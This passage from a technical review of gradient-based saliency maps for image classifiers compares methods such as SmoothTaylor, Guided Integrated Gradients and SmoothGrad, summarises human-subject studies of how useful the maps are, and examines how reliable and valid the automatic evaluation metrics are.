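A 2020 test of SmoothTaylor on 1,000 ImageNet photographs replaced the top-ranked patches with random colours and measured the area under the curve of the network's falling score, where lower is better. On a DenseNet121, Integrated Gradients scored 23.63 with a black baseline and 21.43 when averaged over 20 random baselines, while SmoothTaylor scored 21.13. Most of SmoothTaylor's advantage over Integrated Gradients with a black baseline therefore came from replacing that baseline. An adaptive version of SmoothTaylor reached 19.55, but it chose the noise level for each photograph by running this same test on that photograph.

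SmoothTaylor's score depended on the amount of noise, as the account of zones predicts. With 100 copies, it scored 23.45 at σ = 0.0001, 21.25 at σ = 0.5 and 23.54 at σ = 2.

SmoothTaylor can also give a score near zero to a feature that alone determines the output, even for a simple function. For S(x) = 3x, the score is −3 times the average noise, which approaches zero as the number of noisy copies grows. The scores explain the difference between the output for the clean image and the outputs for its noisy copies, and for a linear function that difference averages to zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would give the feature its full contribution, 3x.

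#### Guided Integrated Gradients

*Guided Integrated Gradients*, by Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, looks for the noise along the path from a black image to the input. As the image brightens, it passes through regions where the gradient is large but mostly points away from the path's direction. Brightening some irrelevant pixels raises the model's score and brightening others lowers it, so the score hardly changes, but each pixel still accumulates an attribution. The gradients at different steps tend to be similar, so these attributions don't average out.

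The remedy changes the path. At each step, the program takes the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values, picks the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives, and moves only those. Pixels with large derivatives wait until later. With γ for the path, the score is

∫ ∂S(γ)/∂xᵢ dγᵢ

Completeness still holds, as it does for any path from baseline to input. The user can set anchors, points where the path must return to the straight line.

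For the earlier function x₁·x₂ + x₃ at (2, 1, 1), the derivatives are (x₂, x₁, 1). From a zero baseline, a first small step makes x₁ twice as large as x₂, so x₁ has the smallest derivative. The path then raises x₁ to 2 while x₂ is almost zero, which barely changes the output. Next x₃ rises and adds 1, and finally x₂ rises and adds 2. The scores are (0, 2, 1), compared with (1, 1, 1) for Integrated Gradients. x₁ scores 0 because the path avoids large derivatives, although removing x₁ would lower the output by 2.

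In 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well the maps located regions that people had marked in ImageNet photographs and in retinal photographs of patients with diabetes. A random map would score 0.5.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Pure gradient | 0.634 | 0.801 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
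| Guided Integrated Gradients, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.773 | 0.637 |

SmoothGrad gave the best result in this table on ImageNet, but on the retinal photographs it did worse than the raw gradient and slightly worse than an edge detector. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser maps suit the retinal photographs. Spreading scores over a neighbourhood helps when the target is a large animal but can harm the result when it is a small lesion. These scores measure location, so they don't show which map best described the network. In a second test, which revealed the top-ranked regions to the Inception network and recorded its confidence, Guided Integrated Gradients with 40 anchors scored 0.551 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.499.

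### Explaining a smoothed function

The central objection to SmoothGrad follows from a line of algebra. The average of the derivatives is the derivative of the average:

mean of ∇S(x + ε) = ∇S̃(x), where S̃(x) = mean of S(x + ε)

With enough copies, SmoothGrad is therefore the exact pure gradient of S̃, a blurred version of the network that is not itself used for classification. Similarly, NoiseGrad explains the average of many networks with noisy weights, and averaging over initialisations explains an ensemble. Bykov and colleagues found that the recommended noise is large enough to change the network's answers, so S̃ may differ considerably from S.

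A defender of smoothing can reply that the pure gradient of the earlier rippled function, x + 0.001·sin(1,000,000x), is right at x = 0 only for tiny changes in x. Averaging the gradient over noise with σ = 0.01 removes the ripple and leaves a slope of 1.

| Change in x | True change | Predicted by the pure gradient (slope 1,001) | Predicted by SmoothGrad (slope 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.0000999 | 0.0001001 | 0.0000001 |
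| 0.1 | between 0.099 and 0.101 | 100.1 | 0.1 |

The slopes of S and S̃ are each accurate for input changes of a particular size. If a user cares about visible changes, the slope of S̃ describes the behavior of S more accurately than the slope of S does.

This reply can be made precise with infidelity, Yeh and colleagues' measure of the squared error between predicted and actual changes. Suppose the changes are normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. An identity known as Stein's lemma gives

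mean of ε·S(x + ε) = σ² · mean of ∇S(x + ε)

It follows that no list of scores has a lower infidelity for this noise than SmoothGrad with the same σ and enough copies.

The guarantee covers only independent noise on every pixel, but people usually ask about the effect of removing a patch. The 2019 results from Yeh and colleagues fit this limit. SmoothGrad more than halved the gradient's infidelity when the test used a noisy baseline, but hardly lowered it when the test removed squares from photographs.

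Smoothing a gradient also doesn't make it measure an input's contribution to the output. For the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input's contribution compared with zero is 1, but noise with σ = 0.5 raises the slope only from 0 to about 0.02, because only about 2% of the noisy copies fall below 1. Rectified Gradient and FORGrad lack even smoothing's limited guarantee, since neither is in general the gradient of any function, so the case for them has to come from experiments.

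### Training a smoother network

Smoothing the network itself also avoids the objection, because its unmodified gradient then varies less and still describes the classifier that people use. Smilkov and colleagues found in 2017 that adding noise to the training images made the maps clearer. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) still describes gradient maps as often noisy and unstable, and combines two changes to training.

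The first is adversarial training, on images altered slightly to mislead the network. The second is a smoothing block placed after the network's first block of layers:

output = A + Conv(G(A))

Here A is the layer's set of feature maps, G blurs each map, and Conv is a learned step that mixes the blurred maps. Adding back the original A helps preserve detail.

On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the results were:

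| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD score, pure gradient (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ROAD score, Integrated Gradients (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Change in the gradient map relative to the change in logits (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

The smoothing block improved the pure gradient's ROAD score, and both changes made the maps more stable when noise was added to the image. But relative to the change in the logits, the gradient maps were slightly less stable than after ordinary training. The ROAD scores come from three different networks, which may react differently to filled-in pixels, so part of the gain may not be due to the maps. The classifier with the cleaner maps also made about nine times as many mistakes.

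## Tests with people

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that an explanation has to be understandable as well as faithful. Their extreme example is a complete list of a network's weights, which is faithful but too long for a person to understand. A saliency map is far shorter, but it might mark exactly the right pixels and still leave its reader unable to predict what the network will do with the next photograph.

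In most experiments with people, participants predict the network's answer for a new image, judge whether an answer is right, or decide whether a network with a planted fault is fit for use. Each task needs a comparison group that sees no map, because participants may do just as well from the images alone.

### Predicting the network's answers

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and tested three classifiers, with about 30 usable participants in each group. Participants studied five photographs with the network's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps, which could have given the answers away. They went through this cycle three times. One group never saw a map, and another saw maps made without the network, which marked whatever stands out in a photograph.

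The result, called utility, is

accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

combined over the three rounds. The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, the second told two plant families apart by their leaves, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the animals, half of the network's answers were wrong, so knowing the species didn't help.

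| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Only Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map on huskies and wolves, while only the pure gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better on leaves. So the pure gradient went from joint last among the real methods to joint first. Leaves differ in fine details such as veins and edges, and a fine-grained map may suit these better than it suits a patch of snow.

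No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image the network uses but not what it responds to there. If a map marks a fox's ear, the reader still doesn't know whether the ear's shape or its colour matters. They support this with their finding that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still gives this explanation. It is plausible, but there were only three tasks, so some other difference between foxes and leaves could be responsible.

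### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special expertise whether a network's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw an attribution map, and others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, as measured by the network. As a control, one group saw maps from a program that marks the main object without using the classifier. Extremal Perturbation, one of the methods they tested, searches for the region that gives the predicted class the highest score.

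| Shown besides label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The maps hardly helped on ImageNet, and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues dropped pure gradients from the study after a pilot in which the maps seemed too noisy to be useful.

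The mix of images affects these results. The network had misclassified two thirds of the photographs, and half of those had been deliberately altered to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore be right about 67% of the time, better than any group did on the dogs. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest to match their proportions in the original collections, the group shown similar photographs moved from near the bottom to first place on dogs, with 82.9% accuracy.

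The same reweighting made maps look useful on ImageNet. People who saw only the label and confidence scored 84.8%, and those who also saw the best maps scored 88.8%. A simple rule that accepts any label above a fixed confidence scored 80.8%. People given any of the three kinds of map beat this rule by about 6 to 8 points, even when they had the main-object map, which contains no information about the classifier. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that people learned anything about the network.

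#### Confidence in wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They hid the class names so that people had to use the explanations. In one task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants accepted 72.4% of the right answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

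In a harder task, participants saw a Grad-CAM map for each of four possible classes. They had to identify both the correct class and the class the network had chosen. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy on each question.

| Photographs | Found the correct class | Found the network's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, network right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Birds, network wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, network right | 51.2% | 48.0% |
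| ImageNet, network wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misclassified a bird, participants could often tell which class it had chosen, but they were no better than chance at identifying the correct one. The maps conveyed something about the network, as an explanation should, but did not help people correct it. A study that measures only whether people catch mistakes would not detect what the maps conveyed.

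Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. *HIVE* gives them little reason to give up that much accuracy for explanations, at least if they hope to catch errors. A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed saliency maps.

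### Finding a planted fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings were:

| Classifier | Pure gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
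|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They were less certain about the classifier that relied on the background, and some still recommended it. Most noticed that its maps did not mark the part of the photograph they expected, so the pure gradient may have helped. However, every group saw maps, so this comparison cannot show how the testers would have done without them.

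A later study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added that control. It had 200 participants and warned only some of them that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue. Besides SmoothGrad, it tested TCAV, which measures whether a network uses a concept that the user names, and a ranking of the most influential training images. The median ratings for a faulty classifier were:

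| Shown besides the predictions | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned and shown TCAV explanations rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad made people more doubtful, but a median rating of 3 would not clearly stop a company from releasing the classifier. Even that one-point difference is uncertain, because warned participants who saw only predictions gave a sound classifier a median of 3 and the faulty one a median of 4.

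#### False alarms

The participants in 2022 didn't see pure gradient maps, but Adebayo and colleagues computed how well such maps would expose a text tag added to the images. They trained one network to rely on the tag and another that ignored it, then used SSIM to compare each network's map with a picture marking only the tag. On dog breeds, the similarity was 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't, so an auditor could easily blame the wrong network. On hand and knee X-rays, the network that relied on the tag scored higher, but only by 0.09.

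*Feature salience* found a similar problem in 2026. One set of networks was trained on images in which a watermark indicated the class, a second on images in which the watermark appeared but did not indicate the class, and a third on images without the watermark. All the attribution methods gave the watermark about the same high relative importance in all three sets.

The pure gradient can still correctly measure sensitivity to tiny changes in the tag, but an auditor wants to know the effect of the whole tag.

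### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly asked people for opinions. In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues used maps of pure gradients from networks with ordinary, adversarial and smoothed adversarial training. They asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether they trusted the classification. People can overrate their understanding in such studies. In *HIVE*, people's average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they saw how well they had done on the task.

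Other studies measure which maps people prefer, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. In *AIM* (2025), 107 participants preferred Grad-CAM maps from a new kind of network to those from a standard one in 70.7% of comparisons. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of a painting that fitted a label such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven maps.

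Two studies from 2026 gave participants tasks with a right answer. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) had 43 participants name an object from a heatmap and the part of the photograph it selected. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu et al., 2021) used a related test that gradually uncovers the picture. In both tests, maps that select recognisable parts score better, whether or not the network relied on those parts. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at maps of photographs containing at least two kinds of object and chose the class that the model was focusing on. A correct choice shows that the map points to one object rather than another, but not that the participant could predict the model's answer for a different photograph.

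None of these five newer studies repeats Colin and colleagues' prediction test, so the best evidence that people can learn something about a network from pure gradients still dates from 2021.

### Whether automatic scores predict human performance

Colin and colleagues compared utility with deletion scores across their six methods and three tasks and found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people.

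Two studies, one by Nguyen and colleagues and one by Kim and colleagues, compared human results with location scores such as the pointing game. In the first, the correlations between these scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. In the second, the scores had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the network's answers.

Automatic scores predicted human performance poorly in all three studies, but only Colin and colleagues tested a faithfulness score, and they tested only deletion. Deletion is an imperfect test of faithfulness, so people may still benefit from a more faithful map even though deletion scores didn't predict utility.

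### What a poor result can mean

When people learn nothing from a map, the map may be wrong, or they may not have had enough practice with it. In the husky task, people trained with pure gradients scored slightly lower than the group without maps in the first test (53.9% against 55.7%) but higher in the third (73.3% against 62.9%). The overall effect wasn't significant, but a study that stopped after five photographs would have shown no benefit.

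The way an explanation is displayed can also affect the results. *HIVE* also tested networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that it hid the numerical strength of each match and showed the examples separately for each class, which is not how those networks combine them. For pure gradients, a little blurring or a different colour scale might affect whether people can read the map at all. Participants' own knowledge can affect the results too, since a dog expert may not need a map to notice that the network has named the wrong breed.

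Researchers could separate some of these causes by giving people the correct map for a network whose rule the researchers had set by hand. If people still couldn't predict the network's answers, the cause would be the presentation, the training or the limits of heatmaps, not the attribution method.

### Matching the metric to the question

A map can also fail because it explains something other than what the user wanted to know. Given a photo of a husky, a user might want to know why the network labelled it "husky", why it labelled it "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", or why it classified it as a dog at all. The ordinary deletion score covers only the first question. In 2025, Elisha and colleagues proposed four more scores, which compare one class with another, compare a class with the rest of its group, test a whole group such as dogs, or compare two groups.

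For a comparison of two classes, let A be the network's answer and B the alternative. The program makes a map of the evidence for B over A, blacks out the top 10% of its pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and computes the area under the curve of

probability of A − probability of B

A higher result is better, because removing the evidence for B should increase A's lead. With invented numbers:

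| Pixels removed | Husky | Shih-tzu | Husky's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Outline shared by both breeds | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Features that favour "shih-tzu" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

An ordinary deletion test for "husky" would reward a map that marks the outline shared by the breeds, since removing that outline lowers the husky probability most. The new score rewards maps that mark the features separating the breeds. The score for a whole group averages the drop in probability over all its classes. If removing some pixels only moves probability from "husky" to another breed, the average drop is zero, which is correct for the question "why a dog?"

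The new scores barely changed the ranking of methods. On two convolutional networks, Iterated Integrated Attributions came first on all four new scores and on ordinary deletion. Three of the four researchers behind the new scores had helped develop that method. Integrated Gradients came last on the new scores and second to last on deletion. The comparison didn't include pure gradients. All four scores rely on blacking out pixels, which has the usual problem of creating images unfamiliar to the network.

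The scores also involve no participants. They are based on assumptions about which questions people ask, and they can't show whether a high-scoring map helps anyone answer those questions. A version of *HIVE*'s four-way choice, with "husky" and "shih-tzu" among the options, could test that directly.

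## Whether the metrics agree and can be trusted

Metrics for saliency maps are hard to check because there is usually no correct map to compare with. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests, since they can't look up a person's true intelligence. They therefore check whether a test is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and whether it is valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. A valid test has to be reliable, but a reliable test may consistently measure the wrong thing. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied these ideas to saliency metrics in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

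### Reliability and validity in a small example

Suppose a metric scores the maps from three methods, A, B and C, on two photographs, and each photograph gives a ranking of the methods. If the metric is reliable between images, the rankings should match. Tomsett and colleagues measure this with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

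Identical rankings give 1, random rankings give about 0, and systematically opposed rankings give a negative value.

| Ranking on photograph 1 | Ranking on photograph 2 | α |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | 1 |
| A, B, C | B, A, C | 0.58 |
| A, B, C | C, B, A | −0.67 |

In the middle row, A has ranks 1 and 2, B has ranks 2 and 1, and C is third both times. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67. Pairing the six ranks at random would give a mean of 1.6, so α is 1 − 0.67/1.6, or 0.58. Researchers often treat values below about 0.65 as unreliable.

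α depends on which methods are compared. Without C, α for the same two photographs is −0.5, because A and B swap places between them. Adding a method that always comes last makes the metric look much more reliable, although the metric is no better at ranking A against B.

Reliability between methods measures whether two methods score well and badly on the same photographs. If method A's scores rank four photographs 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst, and method B's rank them 1, 2, 4, 3, the Spearman correlation between the rankings is 0.8. Researchers can also correlate two metrics' scores for a single method to see whether the metrics measure the same thing.

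None of these statistics shows that a metric is valid. If the correct order is A, B, C, a metric that gives C, B, A on every photograph has a perfect α of 1.

Something like this may have happened with the mosaics of photographs in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. One of the paper's metrics, sensitivity, is the share of the attribution on the target class's tiles that is positive. In 2024, its α on a ResNet-50 was 0.89 for mosaics of cats and sports cars, and 0.98 for mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog. The higher α for the dogs is odd, because the network can hardly tell the two breeds apart. The likely reason is that some methods produce few negative scores, so their sensitivity is close to 1 wherever they put their positive scores, and the metric ranks them near the top on every mosaic. Focus, which measures whether the positive scores fall on the right tiles,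 had an α of 0.81 on the cats and cars but 0.24 on the dogs.

### Ten thousand small photographs

Tomsett and colleagues kept their experiment simple so they could study the metrics closely. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then computed maps for all 10,000 test images using the absolute value of the gradient, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition and a version of SHAP. They added an edge detector and random pixel orderings as controls.

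Two of the metrics removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant. A third removed single pixels and correlated the drop in output with each pixel's score. The researchers filled the gaps with either the average colour or random colours. The α values for the four real methods were:

| Metric | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
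| Least relevant pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All of these are far below 0.65. Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, because the detector consistently ranked low when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

The colour used to replace removed pixels also changed which method ranked best. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked best with average colours and SHAP ranked best with random ones. The pure gradient tied with Deep Taylor Decomposition with average colours and beat it with random ones.

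Removing the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking, so that the edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition did best and gradient times input did worst. Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. First, maps that resemble outlines give low scores to flat areas such as sky, and painting a flat area in the average colour destroys little information. Second, gradient times input and SHAP produce negative scores, and the test first removed the pixels with the most negative scores rather than those with scores closest to zero. Both methods did worse than random orderings across all the images, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less.

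Tomsett and colleagues say their results show what can happen but don't establish how metrics behave in general. Tests on one small network can't do more than that, but later studies used larger networks and more metrics.

### What the larger comparisons found

In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), Li, Bai and colleagues compared seven methods on two networks and two photograph collections. They didn't compute correlations between the metrics, but the averages show how much the choice of metric matters. The third column is the share of a map's brightest area that lies on the object. Class similarity is the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes.

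| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Bright area on object (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure gradient | 0.282 | 0.536 | 0.435 | 0.461 | 0.168 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.384 | 0.551 | 0.470 | 0.990 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.754 | 0.577 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| RISE | 0.434 | 0.750 | 0.217 | −0.239 | 0.002 |

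Of the seven methods, RISE is nearly the best at putting its brightest pixel on the object but the worst at keeping its bright area there. Guided Backpropagation gives almost the same map for the most and least likely classes, yet it beats the pure gradient on every other metric.

The pure gradient came last on insertion and stability, but first on a test with pasted objects. Li and colleagues pasted objects into scenes and trained a network to recognise the scenes, which should make the objects irrelevant. They counted how often an area received more attribution with an object in it than without. This happened in about 0.5% of images for the pure gradient, compared with 20% or 28%, depending on the network, for the worst of the five methods tested.

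*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) extended the work of Tomsett and colleagues to 14 methods and eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Most metrics correlated fairly weakly with one another. Rankings of the methods were usually most consistent on simple datasets such as MNIST, and no metric was the most reliable on every dataset. On some datasets the pure gradient and gradient times input did nearly as well as methods that need far more computation.

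Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, did find metrics that agreed. They ran 14 metrics on nine methods and three dummy maps, which were random noise, an edge detector and a bright spot in the middle of the picture. They averaged each method's scores over 2,000 images and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ:

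τ = (pairs of methods in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Twelve maps make 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 means that about three pairs are in the opposite order.

| Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two measures of how concentrated the scores are | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Largest and average change under small disturbances | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
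| Weight randomisation and Random Logit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The first two rows agree because the metrics are close variants of each other. The comparison between weight randomisation and Random Logit is more interesting, since one test changes the network and the other changes the class. They ordered eight of the 66 pairs of methods differently on ImageNet. No pair of faithfulness metrics had a significant correlation in all three settings, although researchers use these metrics most. The pair that came closest had correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on the two ImageNet networks, and both of its metrics correlate scores with drops in output.

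### Correlating images is not the same as correlating methods

Some of these studies seem to disagree about how much the replacement colour matters. Gevaert and colleagues compared versions of the same metric that filled gaps with the average colour, a blurred copy or random values. On ImageNet the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, and they concluded that different versions are mostly redundant. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for four versions of deletion. But Stassin and colleagues found that for deletion of single pixels, changing the replacement value sometimes brought the correlation below 0.2, which means more than 26 of the 66 pairs changed order.

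The studies correlated different things. Gevaert and colleagues, like Vandersmissen and Oramas, took one method at a time and tested whether two versions of a metric gave high scores to the same images. Stassin and colleagues averaged the scores over the images and tested whether two versions ranked the methods in the same order. Someone choosing between methods needs the second kind of agreement, which the first doesn't guarantee. If random colours lower every SHAP score by the same amount and don't change the other methods' scores, the correlation across images is still perfect for each method, but SHAP can drop in the ranking.

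Correlations across images can also reflect the photographs more than the maps. Suppose two photographs have equally good maps, but the network's confidence is 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second. If confidence falls to zero in a straight line during deletion and rises back in a straight line during insertion, the area under the confidence curve is 0.45 for the first photograph and 0.20 for the second on both tests. A large area is good for insertion and bad for deletion, so the two tests rank the maps in opposite order, only because the network is more confident about the first photograph.

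This makes one of Vandersmissen and Oramas's main results hard to interpret. For each of eight methods on a ResNet-50, they found that insertion and deletion had a correlation between −0.72 and −0.64, and concluded that the two tests define a good explanation in opposite ways. They write in their method section that they reversed scores where necessary so that a higher rank always meant a better map. If so, differences in confidence could produce at least part of the negative correlation. However, they describe the result as higher insertion scores going with lower deletion scores, which would mean that the tests agree if the scores had not been reversed.

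They also found that deletion and ROAD, the version that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, had correlations of 0.70 to 0.93, and suggested that the cheaper test may often be enough. The averages for whole methods are less reassuring. Gradient-based methods did comparatively well on deletion, but SmoothGrad had the worst ROAD score of all eight methods, 0.447, and RISE had the second best, 0.170. (The text counts gradient-based methods among the better ones on ROAD, which doesn't fit the published scores.)

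### Quantus, and what its settings decide

Many researchers now run these tests with Quantus, an open-source library from Hedström and colleagues that puts metrics into six families.

| Family | What its metrics check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the scores predict how the output responds to changed pixels | Deletion |
| Robustness | Whether similar images get similar maps | Max-Sensitivity |
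| Randomisation | Whether the map changes with the weights or the class | Random Logit |
| Localisation | Whether the scores fall on a marked object | Pointing game |
| Complexity | Whether a few pixels hold most of the attribution | Entropy of the scores |
| Axiomatic | Whether the map has a required formal property | Completeness |

A shared library removes accidental differences between laboratories' code, but users still have to choose a replacement value, the number of pixels per step, the size of a disturbance and whether to ignore signs. Users who accept the defaults are making these choices too.

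Stassin and colleagues took their 14 metrics from Quantus but had to change one of them. That metric restores pixels from the least to the most important and checks that the network's confidence never falls. It originally returned only true or false, and it returned false for nearly every map. They made it return the share of steps on which the confidence didn't fall, so that it could distinguish between methods.

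The ranking of methods in a stability test can depend on the size of the disturbance. When Li and colleagues varied the radius for Max-Sensitivity, RISE and occlusion were the most stable under small disturbances, but RISE and contrastive excitation backpropagation were the most stable under stronger ones. These results come from only five images. They recommend a radius that matches the disturbances expected in practice, which is sensible for a camera with a known amount of noise but harder to apply to photographs from the internet.

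Computing time also affects the settings. One stability test of one method took Stassin and colleagues about 22 hours on a graphics card with five jobs in parallel, even after they reduced the number of disturbed copies per image to ten. Since Max-Sensitivity is the largest change found, using fewer copies usually makes a method look more stable.

#### Testing a metric by disturbing it

MetaQuantus, a companion to Quantus, evaluates the metrics. It applies two kinds of change to the image or the network's weights. A minor change barely affects the network's predictions, so a good metric should give nearly the same scores and the same ranking of methods as before. A disruptive change alters the predictions, so the scores should change and the maps should be rated worse. MetaQuantus averages two results for each kind of change into a single number between 0 and 1.

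A metric that always returned the same scores would pass both checks for minor changes and fail both for disruptive ones, so it would get about 0.5. For comparison, Hedström and colleagues reported in 2024 that their versions of the weight randomisation test got 0.52 to 0.74.

A high result wouldn't prove that a metric is valid either. A metric could ignore the map and score each method by adding a fixed bonus for that method to the network's confidence in its original answer. Minor changes would barely affect its scores or ranking, and disruptive changes would lower every score, so it should do well on all four checks.

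### Faulty metrics or different properties

There are two ways to read the disagreement. The metrics may be bad measurements of one quality, or good measurements of several.

Some disagreement between metrics clearly doesn't come from faulty measurement. Stassin and colleagues found no significant correlation between metrics from different families on either ImageNet network. There is no reason to expect one, because a stable map can be wrong and a faithful map of an erratic network has to be unstable. Two faithfulness tests can also disagree without either being in error, as deletion and insertion did for the product of two inputs. Shanklin and colleagues proved in 2026 that infidelity can contradict tests based on the top-ranked features, and their proof doesn't assume any measurement error.

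Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred Integrated Gradients maps, which are sparse, and measured them again. Insertion scores improved considerably, deletion scores became slightly worse, and the pointing game score rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%. The insertion and deletion results are consistent with the view that insertion rewards broad regions while deletion rewards a few decisive pixels.

However, one result in that experiment looks more like a fault in the metric. To measure average drop, the tester multiplies the photograph by the map and records how much confidence the network loses. With Integrated Gradients, the loss was 97% before the map was blurred and 45% after. A sparse map turns most of the photograph black, so the network may lose confidence because the picture is dark, even if the map marks the right pixels. When Vandersmissen and Oramas turned the map into a mask that kept the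 highest-ranked half of the pixels at full brightness, the metric behaved more as they expected.

The dummy maps provide the best evidence of faults in the metrics. In Stassin and colleagues' deletion tests with a ResNet-50, random noise ranked well. Another faithfulness metric ranked the map with a bright spot in the middle best on one dataset and worst on another. No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummy maps near the bottom for every network and dataset.

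The bright spot is not a fully fair control, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so removing the middle may hurt the prediction. An edge detector could do well for a similar reason. Random noise, however, doesn't depend on where the subject is. It probably does well because scattered gaps damage the whole photograph at once, in which case the network would be reacting to an unfamiliar input.

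Tests with a known answer give similar evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 study of a network with hand-set weights, removal tests ranked the methods less accurately when the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. Poolpol and colleagues' 2026 study of breast scans is a practical example, in which black masking hid the difference between the methods and a random ranking.

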